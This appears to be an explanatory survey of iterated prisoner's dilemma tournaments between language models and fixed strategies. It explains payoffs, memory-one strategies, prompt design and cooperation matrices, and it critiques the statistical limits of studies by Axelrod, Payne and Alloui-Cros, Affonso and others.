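# Round-robin prisoner's dilemma tournaments among language models: cooperation matrices, strategy clusters and their statistical limits

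## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a round-robin tournament is set up

In a round-robin prisoner's dilemma tournament, every player plays the same repeated game against every other player. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect, and the experimenter records how often each player cooperated with each opponent. Researchers have run these tournaments between short computer programs since about 1980, and more recently between large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

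Part of the reason is that companies have started to let language models negotiate and buy things on people's behalf. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, argues that the usual tests of ability leave out how a model behaves towards the other party. A tournament records that behaviour in a cooperation matrix, a table with a row and a column for every player. Researchers then rank the models or group those that play alike. Both the rankings and the groups are sensitive to choices that seem minor, such as who else entered and whether the players knew when the game would end.

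### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tournaments leave out the story and score the game in points. Both players choose at the same time, and their two choices together determine how many points each earns. In each cell below, the first number is the player's points and the second is the opponent's.

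| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker's payoff (S = 0). If the opponent cooperates, the player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the opponent defects, the player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection pays better in both cases, so it is called the dominant choice. The same is true for the opponent, so both players defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

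Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this trap. Most researchers also require 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. Without that condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. Within these limits, the exact payoffs still affect how often players cooperate. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) cites a 1965 comparison of seven versions of the game, in which the cooperation rate ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%.

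### Repetition and the last round

A match is a sequence of rounds between the same two players. After the first round, each player can reward or punish the opponent's previous move, so defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later ones.

How much this changes depends on how likely the match is to continue. Suppose the match ends after each round with probability p, the stopping probability, so it lasts 1/p rounds on average. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. A player who always cooperates against this opponent expects 3/p points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 1/p. Cooperation is therefore worth more whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.1, always cooperating earns an expected 30 points and always defecting earns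 14.

Against a more lenient opponent, cooperation is the better choice only if the match is expected to last longer. If the opponent copies the player's previous move, the player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and score 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation beats that pattern only when p is below one third. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperation is never the better choice, whatever the value of p. Repetition rewards cooperation with opponents who respond to it, and a player has to find out during the match whether its opponent does.

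A known final round removes the incentive to cooperate, by an argument called backward induction. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can be rewarded or punished later for what they do in it, so both should defect. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

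People do not fully follow this argument. The theory predicts no cooperation in the last round, but Affonso puts the human cooperation rate there at roughly 10 to 20% in such experiments. Still, a match with an announced length tests something different from one with an uncertain end.

### Fixed strategies and the five numbers that describe them

Many tournaments include fixed strategies, which are hand-written rules that play alongside the language models. They are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what they will do and every model faces the same opponent. Six fixed strategies recur throughout this literature.

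All six are memory-one strategies, meaning that their next move depends only on the previous round. *Axelrod's tournament* (Blok, 2018), a teaching simulation, describes such a strategy with five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the column headings below, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, with the player's own move first, so "After CD" means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

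| Strategy | Rule | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Plays tit-for-tat, but lets one defection in ten pass | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
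| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (also called Pavlov) | Repeats its move after earning 5 or 3, switches after 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The one-in-ten figure for generous tit-for-tat is a convention. Affonso uses it, and so do Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.

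All of these rules except always defect play identically while everyone cooperates, but they respond differently to a single stray defection. Two players who always cooperate keep cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until the match ends, while the generous version eventually lets a defection pass, which ends the cycle. Two grim triggers never cooperate again. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round, treat the resulting 1 point as a loss, and return to cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift does badly against always defect, because it cooperates every second round and gets the lowest payoff each time.

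Five numbers cannot capture every rule. A strategy called gradual answers each new defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed so far, which requires a longer memory. A rule such as "cooperate, but defect in round ten" depends on the round number. Language models usually have both the history and the round number in their prompts, so a memory-one description of a model averages over its behaviour and can hide such rules.

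### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod set the pattern that the language-model tournaments follow. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to play it, and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. He ranked the programs by total points, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points per match. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points, and unbroken mutual defection 200.

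Axelrod then published the results and ran a second tournament, with 63 strategies and match lengths that the entrants did not know. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is easy for an opponent to understand. The top eight programs in the first tournament also never defected first.

The tournaments did not justify treating this as general advice about how to behave, as many readers did for decades. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, since it defects only after the opponent has done so. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the first tournament by matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last of the 15 players. They also used the recorded scores to replay the tournament in two stages, with group winners advancing to a final, for all 756,756 ways of forming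 the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, while the program that had originally finished second won 30%. In the original tournament, the order of the top eight depended largely on their scores against two lower-ranked programs.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a related but more elaborate strategy won 31%. Axelrod had run the tournament only once, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner. The team then added every other strategy in a modern software library. According to the accompanying blog post, *A new preprint* (2025), the best of the original entries came 16th in this larger field, and almost all the strategies ahead of it had been trained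 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

So tit-for-tat's victory reproduces, but it also depended on the strategies it played against. This caution applies even more to tournaments among language models, which usually have far fewer than 63 entrants.

### A match between two language models

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, reports an early all-against-all tournament among language models. The paper appeared in 2025, but its five models (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) date from 2022 and 2023, so the findings are now historical. The players knew that each match would last ten rounds, and the payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0. One opponent with a fixed strategy defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, as grim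 trigger would have, and won by 90 points to 10. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

The procedure has outlived the models. Affonso's tournament of 2026 uses the same three-part prompt, and a match in it runs as follows.

1. The tournament program writes a separate prompt for each model. The prompt opens with the rules: the two options, the points for each of the four outcomes, and the number of rounds.
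2. Below the rules comes the history, a list of what both players chose and earned in every earlier round. Each prompt gives it from that model's own side, so "you chose J, the other player chose F" in one prompt becomes the reverse in the other.
3. The prompt closes with the query, a request for this round's choice.
4. The program sends each prompt to its model and passes neither answer on. One reply may arrive seconds before the other, but since neither model sees the other's current choice, the choices count as simultaneous.
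5. The program searches each reply for one of the permitted labels and translates it back into "cooperate" or "defect". This step is called parsing.
6. It looks up the payoffs, adds the round to both histories and starts again at the first step.

The models keep no memory of the match between calls, so whoever writes the prompt decides how much of the history they can use. Affonso supplies the full history. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) includes at most the ten most recent rounds. By round twelve, a defection in round one is no longer in that prompt, and a model can keep punishing it only by continuing its own recent run of defections. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) supplies the earlier rounds as chat messages.

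Researchers also differ on what to call the options. One version of the prompt in *The Model's Dilemma*, a web project that recreates Axelrod's tournament with language models, names the prisoner's dilemma and asks for the word "cooperate" or "defect". A model trained on thousands of pages about the game may then give the textbook answer. Akata and colleagues used the letters J and F to avoid this, Affonso draws one of six pairs of letters at random for each match, and the prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) offers a choice between blue and yellow. Such labels may not disguise the game much, since its payoffs are famous.

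The order of the options in the prompt can also affect a model's choice. Akata and colleagues tried several smaller open models and left them out of the main experiments because they picked the first option more than 95% of the time. In a cooperation matrix, such a model would seem to almost always cooperate or almost always defect, depending on which option the prompt listed first. Affonso shuffles the order in every round.

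The tournaments differ most in what they tell the models about when a match will end. Akata and colleagues announce ten rounds, as does Affonso, so backward induction applies. Payne and Alloui-Cros state a stopping probability of 10, 25 or 75%, depending on the tournament. By the arithmetic above, cooperation against tit-for-tat is worthwhile at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. *The Model's Dilemma* tells the players only that the game could end soon or go on for many more rounds.

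The required answer format also varies. Payne and Alloui-Cros ask for the reasoning first, then a single letter, C or D. *The Model's Dilemma* requires the move before the reasoning, so the written reasoning cannot have influenced the move, though some models work through a problem privately before they write anything. Strict formats are used because a reply that the program misreads is recorded as if it were a real choice.

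Most models answer with some randomness, which the experimenter controls through a setting called temperature. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer. Affonso set it to 1, where the same prompt can produce cooperation one time and defection the next. A single match is then weak evidence of how two models usually play each other, and Affonso ran five for each pair among 16 of the models.

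### From matches to a matrix

A round-robin with n players has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each player meets n − 1 others and multiplying by n counts every pair twice. Payne and Alloui-Cros enter 24 players, so one full round-robin takes 276 matches. Many tournaments add self-play, in which a model meets a second copy of itself, and this adds n pairings. Sixteen models therefore make 120 pairs plus 16 self-play pairings, or 136. With five matches per pairing, ten rounds per match and two model calls per round, the tournament requires 13,600 calls. Doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of calls, which partly explains why tournaments include few models and repeat each pairing only a few times.

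A tournament with three fixed strategies is small enough to work through by hand. If the entrants are one tit-for-tat, one always defect and one always cooperate, and each pair plays ten rounds with no self-play, there are three matches.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round against always defect and scores 0 points to its opponent's 5. Both defect in every later round and score 1 point each time, so the match ends 9 to 14. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate never defect against each other, and both finish with 30 points. Always defect scores 5 points in every round against always cooperate and wins 50 to 0.

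Always defect wins with 64 points, against 39 for tit-for-tat and 30 for always cooperate. It scores 50 of its points against always cooperate, which never retaliates.

Each entry in the cooperation matrix for the same three matches is the share of rounds in which the row player cooperated against the column player.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
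| Tit-for-tat | – | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Always defect | 0 | – | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |

Every match fills two cells, one for each player, and the two can differ. Always cooperate has 1.0 against always defect, which has 0 in return. A row shows how often a player cooperates with others, and a column shows how often others cooperate with it. The diagonal is empty because there was no self-play. Self-play would fill it with 1.0, 0 and 1.0 and raise the totals to 69, 74 and 60, reducing always defect's lead from 25 points to 5.

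If three copies of tit-for-tat enter instead of one, as separate players that also meet one another, the field has five players and ten matches. Each tit-for-tat earns 30 points against each of the other two copies, 9 against always defect and 30 against always cooperate, for a total of 99. Always defect earns 14 against each tit-for-tat and 50 against always cooperate, for a total of 92. Always cooperate earns 30 against each tit-for-tat and nothing against always defect, for a total of 90. Tit-for-tat moves from a distant second to first, although no player has changed its rule and every pairing from the smaller field ends with the same score.

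With k copies of tit-for-tat in the field, each copy scores 30k + 9 and always defect scores 14k + 50. Always defect therefore still outscores tit-for-tat when there are two copies (78 to 69), but tit-for-tat scores higher when there are three (99 to 92). Tit-for-tat's average cooperation rate also rises, from 55% of its rounds in the small field to 77.5% in the field with three copies. The program is the same in both fields, but a reader who saw only the two averages might conclude that it had been changed to cooperate more.

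A similar effect may occur when a tournament includes several related models from one company, to the extent that they play alike. Payne and Alloui-Cros build this effect into their design by letting successful players multiply between phases. Other researchers have looked for ranking methods whose results extra copies cannot easily change.

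## Seven tournaments that mixed language models with fixed strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which high scorers gained copies between phases and low scorers lost them. The players were fixed strategies and language models from OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic added in the last tournament. The models made 31,949 choices and wrote a short reason for each.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Google's Gemini adapts its play to the situation, that OpenAI's models cooperate more or less regardless of the situation, and that the models reason about the game instead of recalling what others have written about it. Their evidence that Gemini defects when matches are very short is strong. The finer differences between the models are much less certain, because each tournament ran only once and the models mostly played against fixed strategies.

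### The players and the reproduction rule

The first six tournaments used ten fixed strategies. Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and gradual all took part, along with five less familiar rules:

- Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat.
- Prober plays cooperate, defect, cooperate. If the opponent lets the defection pass, it switches to tit-for-tat, and otherwise it defects for good.
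- Alternator cooperates and defects in turn.
- Random cooperates half the time.
- Bayesian estimates how likely the opponent is to be tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect. It updates the estimate after every move and plays the best response to the likeliest candidate.

Two copies of each strategy entered, plus two copies of an OpenAI model and two of a Gemini model, making 24 players. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call the basic models, and four used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they call advanced. In one of these four, the mutation tournament, the researchers put a Random player back in at each phase. The last tournament, the "LLM showdown", had 20 players, with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have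 distinct strategic fingerprints* cautions that these models were relatively small and in some cases already old at the time, so stronger ones may play differently.

Each tournament had five phases, and each phase was a full round-robin. After a phase, the number of copies of each strategy changed by this rule:

new copies = old copies × (the strategy's points per move ÷ the average points per move)²

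The average counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. Squaring exaggerates the differences between strategies. The rule roughly resembles replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it outscores the average.

The results are rarely whole numbers, so the program rounds them and then corrects the total. If there are too few players, it adds copies of the highest scorer. If there are too many, it removes copies of the lowest scorer. Here is one update for an invented field of four strategies with two copies each, where the average is 2.5 points per move:

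| Strategy | Points per move | Relative score | New copies before rounding | Rounded | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.75 | 1.10 | 2.42 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2.70 | 1.08 | 2.33 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2.65 | 1.06 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1.90 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding fills only seven of the eight places. The last place goes to A rather than B, although B scored only 0.05 points per move less.

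Rounding also makes it harder for a strategy with few copies to gain or lose one, so an early lead makes further growth easier. Ignoring the correction, a strategy with two copies stays at two unless it scores at least 12% above the average or more than 13% below it. A strategy with seven copies gains an eighth copy by scoring 3.5% above the average.

### Survival and cooperation

The table gives each model's cooperation rate over the whole tournament and its number of copies in the first and last phases.

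| Tournament | Stopping probability | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini copies | OpenAI copies | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Win-stay lose-shift (6) |
| Basic models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Advanced models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Advanced models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | All equal (2) |
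| Advanced models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Advanced models with mutation | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | Bayesian, generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Showdown | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 | Bayesian, Gemini (6 each) |

Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the showdown, cooperated in 95.8% of its moves and went from four copies to five.

When the advanced models played with a 25% stopping probability, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this probability an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot". The strategies still differed in points per move, with Gemini ranking fourth and OpenAI eighth, but neither was far enough from the average for its number of copies to change after rounding.

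The clearest result is that Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2.2% in the tournament with a 75% stopping probability. At that probability, defecting against tit-for-tat scores higher on average than cooperating. Gemini made roughly 1,450 moves there, so chance can't explain such a low rate.

Short matches can explain OpenAI's rise to 95.7% cooperation, which looks like the opposite reaction and which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as a shift to nearly pure cooperation. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three moves in four are opening moves. Tit-for-tat always opens with cooperation, so against the same opponents it would also have cooperated in roughly nine moves out of ten. OpenAI's model opened with cooperation every time and retaliated in five of the six cases where the opponent defected and the match continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros put its total at 194 decisions,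 but five defections give 95.7% only if the total was about 116, which also fits the expected match length.

The model still failed to adjust, since it never opened with a defection. Every fixed strategy that starts by cooperating also failed to adjust, and all of them died out too. Gemini won by eliminating the players it had exploited, and by the fourth phase only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat remained. Both open with defection, so they earned about 1 point per move against each other, a third of what they would have earned by cooperating.

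### How long the matches lasted

If a match has probability p of ending after each round, its length has a mean of 1/p rounds and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Payne and Alloui-Cros also capped matches at 30 rounds, which matters only at a stopping probability of 10%, where about one match in 21 reaches the cap.

| Stopping probability | Mean rounds | Standard deviation | Figures in the paper |
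|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (9.6 with the cap) | 9.5 (8.1 with the cap) | 9 ± 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.5 | 3 ± 1 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.3 ± 0.1 |

The paper's mean match lengths of 9 and 3 rounds leave out the first round, while its mean of 1.3 includes it. The move counts confirm that with a 25% chance of ending after each round, the mean is about 4 rounds, not 3. In that condition, four language-model players each had 23 matches in each of five phases, or 460 in all. They made 1,800 moves in one tournament and 1,729 in the other, which is 3.9 and 3.8 rounds per match.

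The larger error is in the spread. If the ± figures are standard deviations, they are several times too small, and match lengths varied much more than a reader would expect. This affects any comparison of points per match. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.65 points against win-stay lose-shift over 20 matches, and the older Gemini averaged 29.34 over 38. Payne and Alloui-Cros credit the newer model's steadier cooperation. But no player can earn more than 3 points per round against win-stay lose-shift, plus 2 points for a well-timed final defection. An average of 37.65 therefore requires matches averaging at least about 12 rounds, when the expected length was 9.6, so some of the improvement came from matches that happened to run long.

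### The strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros described each model's style by calculating how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They call these four numbers a strategic fingerprint, which is the memory-one description without the opening move. The column headings again give the model's own move first. All figures are for the advanced models and Claude.

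| Model | Tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| OpenAI | 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 10%, mutation | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
| OpenAI | Showdown | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini | 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini | 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
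| Gemini | 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini | 10%, mutation | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| Gemini | Showdown | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Claude | Showdown | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

Outside the 75% tournament, the models behave almost identically while both players cooperate, but they differ after somebody defects. Gemini rarely returns to cooperation, and its numbers are close to those of grim trigger (1, 0, 0, 0). OpenAI's model forgives more often in every tournament, and Claude forgives most. That ordering is consistent enough to take seriously for these particular models.

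The "fingerprint" numbers are less stable than the word implies. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's model returned to cooperation 15.5% of the time in the ordinary 10% tournament and 47.3% of the time in the showdown. The model and the stopping probability were the same, and the main difference was the opponents. For example, the showdown did not include Prober or suspicious tit-for-tat. The average response to a defection depends on what kinds of opponents defected and when.

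Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret such shifts as adaptation to the tournament, and suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the showdown because it recognised that it was among other sophisticated players. But each prompt contained only the current match, so Gemini had no information about the rest of the field. It could respond to its current opponent, which in the showdown was usually cooperative. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat would also have cooperated more there.

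### One run of each tournament

Each condition was run once, and each phase started with the population left by the previous one, so the five phases are not independent tests. A strategy that gets lucky in the first phase enters the second with more copies, and every other player then meets it more often.

The ordinary 10% tournament and the mutation tournament happen to show how large this effect can be, because they used the same advanced models and began with the same 24 players. Their first phases were in effect repeats of each other, since no Random player had yet been put back. After that phase, Bayesian had four copies in the ordinary tournament and two in the mutation tournament. It finished with seven and four, respectively.

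This affects one of the paper's main claims, that Gemini copes better with noise. Payne and Alloui-Cros base the claim on the fact that OpenAI's model finished ahead of Gemini in the ordinary tournament, by three copies to two, while Gemini finished ahead in the mutation tournament, with three copies according to the population table (the discussion gives four). But Gemini gained its extra copy from the scores of the first phase, before the mutation rule could affect play, and gained none afterwards. The mutation tournament was also no noisier overall, since the Random players in each phase add up to six in both tournaments.

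Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and gradual play identically in the first two rounds, and only one match in 16 in the 75% tournament reaches a third. Yet gradual lost both its copies after the first phase, while each of the other three kept two. The difference must be mostly luck, which the correction for surplus players may have magnified.

Repeating each tournament many times would have shown which results were stable. Knight and colleagues did this for Axelrod's second tournament, but they still warn against generalising from the strategies entered in it.

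The choice of opponents also limits the conclusions. In the opening phase of the 24-player tournaments, only six of the 276 matches were between two language models, and two of those six were between copies of the same model. Each language-model player played 20 of its 23 matches against fixed strategies. The results therefore show a good deal about how GPT-4o mini treats tit-for-tat or Prober, but little about how it treats Gemini. The showdown is better, with 66 of 190 opening matches between language models, but its fingerprints still pool those matches with matches against Bayesian and Random.

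### Do the written reasons show reasoning?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not have succeeded by memory alone, because no published text covers matches against these language models and the random endings made every match different. They also point out that OpenAI's and Google's models were presumably trained on the same literature about the game and still played differently.

Neither point rules out recall. A model can memorise tit-for-tat and apply it to opponents that nobody has written about. Companies also train their models differently, so two models may learn different habits from the same texts.

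The models' written reasons are more informative. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a random tenth of them, recording whether each reason mentioned how long the match might last and whether it discussed the opponent's strategy. In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 labelled reasons mentioned the length, and Gemini cooperated in only one of those 146. OpenAI's model mentioned the length in three in ten of its labelled reasons.

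In the exception, Gemini calculated that a match with a 75% stopping probability would last four rounds on average, which is the right answer for 25%, and then chose to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the mistake would not have mattered if Gemini had chosen its move first and made up a reason afterwards. OpenAI's model made a similar mistake when it described a match as unbroken cooperation just after its opponent had defected, and it then cooperated again. These examples suggest that the written text influenced the move, but they don't rule out recall. In the same passage as its miscalculation, Gemini named tit-for-tat and praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which is Axelrod's own account of why it won.

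The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI's model considered the opponent's strategy after a defection, it retaliated 76.2% of the time. It never retaliated when it did not consider the strategy, but there were only about 23 such cases. One of the two labelling models also counted any reference to the opponent's past moves as considering its strategy. An explanation for retaliating will almost always mention the defection, so some of the correlation comes from the definition.

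*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tests the link more directly by altering a model's reasoning. It uses a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 250 matches against five fixed strategies. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured how the model's predictions for the later text changed. They also stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model which strategy it was facing and what it would play. Its answer about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move. This supports the idea that written reasoning can guide play, at least in a model trained to reason at length.

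In the same experiment, when the model and tit-for-tat fell into a run of mutual defection, the model often concluded that its opponent always defects, and so kept defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning. The researchers also found signs of concepts such as exploitation in the model's internal activity well before the word appeared in the text, so the written reasoning is an incomplete record.

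Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to change the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the stopping probability but kept the well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation became the best outcome for each player. In a separate test, they renamed the moves and kept the payoffs the same. They report that models did not respond enough to the changed incentives. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which cooperation gives the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that still defects in most rounds of that game is repeating the familiar pattern of play rather than responding to the payoffs.

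### Two other mixed fields

A Microsoft study, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, addresses two weaknesses of the seven tournaments by using 240 fixed strategies instead of ten and playing each pair with 20 different random seeds. Some matches lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew in advance, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers report that language models did at least as well as the best fixed strategies, but they do not name the models, and they judge performance partly by matches won, which puts tit-for-tat at a disadvantage.

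The study also tested how models respond when an opponent changes strategy mid-match. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20 percentage points and then slowly recovered. Ten people played under the same conditions. According to the results table, they needed 5.4 rounds to adjust after a switch, while the best model needed 3.7.

The paper's inconsistencies make it hard to know how far to trust this comparison. The table contradicts the introduction's claim that the models adapted more slowly than people. It also contradicts the conclusion's claim that people cooperated more after the switch, since it lists 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. Some of the payoffs also look impossible. The table lists 4.25 points per round for the model against fixed opponents, but a player with the model's reported cooperation rate of 81.4% can earn at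 most 3.37 under the stated rules. Unless the payoffs are in some other unit, the cooperation rate, the payoff or both are wrong.

*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* is closer to the design of Payne and Alloui-Cros, with five phases and a population that changes according to score. It has 28 agents: 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 fixed strategies and three learning algorithms. It varies the expected match length, the temperature and whether players can keep track of whom they are facing. Because it includes 12 models, a larger share of the pairings is between language models, 66 of 378 (17%) if each agent enters once.

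Most of these models kept cooperating at high rates even when matches were short. Only GPT-5-mini clearly adjusted its play to the expected length. In the seven earlier tournaments, Google's model made this adjustment and OpenAI's did not, so sensitivity to match length seems to depend more on the particular model than on the company that made it.

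## A cooperation matrix for sixteen models

In the tournaments described so far, language models mostly played against fixed strategies. Affonso had 16 language models play each other in every pairing, and each also played a copy of itself. This produced one of the largest cooperation matrices for language models.

The study also found that GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The two models faced different opponents, and only GPT-5 Nano is in the matrix. Different opponents can't account for a gap this large, but some of the study's other comparisons are less secure. The best-supported comparisons are between models that played under the same conditions. These show that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across generations of Google's Flash models, and that Anthropic's large models cooperated more than other large models.

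### Two groups of models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The standard prisoner's dilemma was one of them.

Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played a full round-robin of 136 pairings, and each pairing played five matches of every game. The models also played against fixed strategies, 13 of them in the prisoner's dilemma.

The other nine were larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They played only the fixed strategies, and each model faced each strategy once per game. Affonso says this was because they cost 10 to 30 times as much as the cheaper models.

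The whole study cost $1,950, or just under four cents per match, although the costs listed for each developer add up to $1,911. A complete prisoner's dilemma matrix needs 680 matches, about 1.3% of the 51,906 in the dataset, and would cost about $26 at the average price.

Adding the nine large models to that matrix would have taken another 945 matches. Even if every player had cost as much as Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model at about 15 cents per match, the total would have been about $290. Cost is a good reason to exclude the large models from a 38-game round-robin, but a weaker reason to exclude them from the prisoner's dilemma alone.

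In most rounds in the dataset, a model played against a fixed strategy. The models made 826,990 choices in 578,425 rounds. A round between two models usually adds two choices to that total, and a round against a fixed strategy adds one, so about 43% of rounds were between two models. A model's average cooperation rate therefore includes many rounds that are not in the matrix.

### How to read the matrix

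Affonso presents the matrix as a heat map, with the models grouped by developer. Each cell averages one model's 50 choices over five matches of ten rounds.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) publishes the numbers for a smaller matrix that is easier to learn from. Four open models played 50-round matches in every pairing. Each pair of different models played 10 matches in each seat order, and each model played itself 10 or 15 times.

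They report a distance from mutual defection instead of cooperation rates. If the two players cooperate at rates a and b, the distance is √(2a² + 2b²). It is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. The pairings of larger models all scored exactly 2.00, so both players cooperated in every round. The pairings of a larger model with Llama-3-8B scored between 0.07 and 0.09, which means that neither player cooperated in more than about 5 or 6% of rounds. Converted to cooperation rates, the matrix looks like this:

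| | Against Llama-3-8B | Against Llama-3-70B | Against Qwen2.5-32B | Against Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.02 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | at most 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | at most 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | at most 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama-3-70B always cooperates with its copy, so its diagonal entry is 1.00. Its average against the three other models is only about 0.68, because it stops cooperating with Llama-3-8B almost at once. If another model like Llama-3-8B replaced one of the Qwen models, that average would fall to about 0.37 and the diagonal entry would not change.

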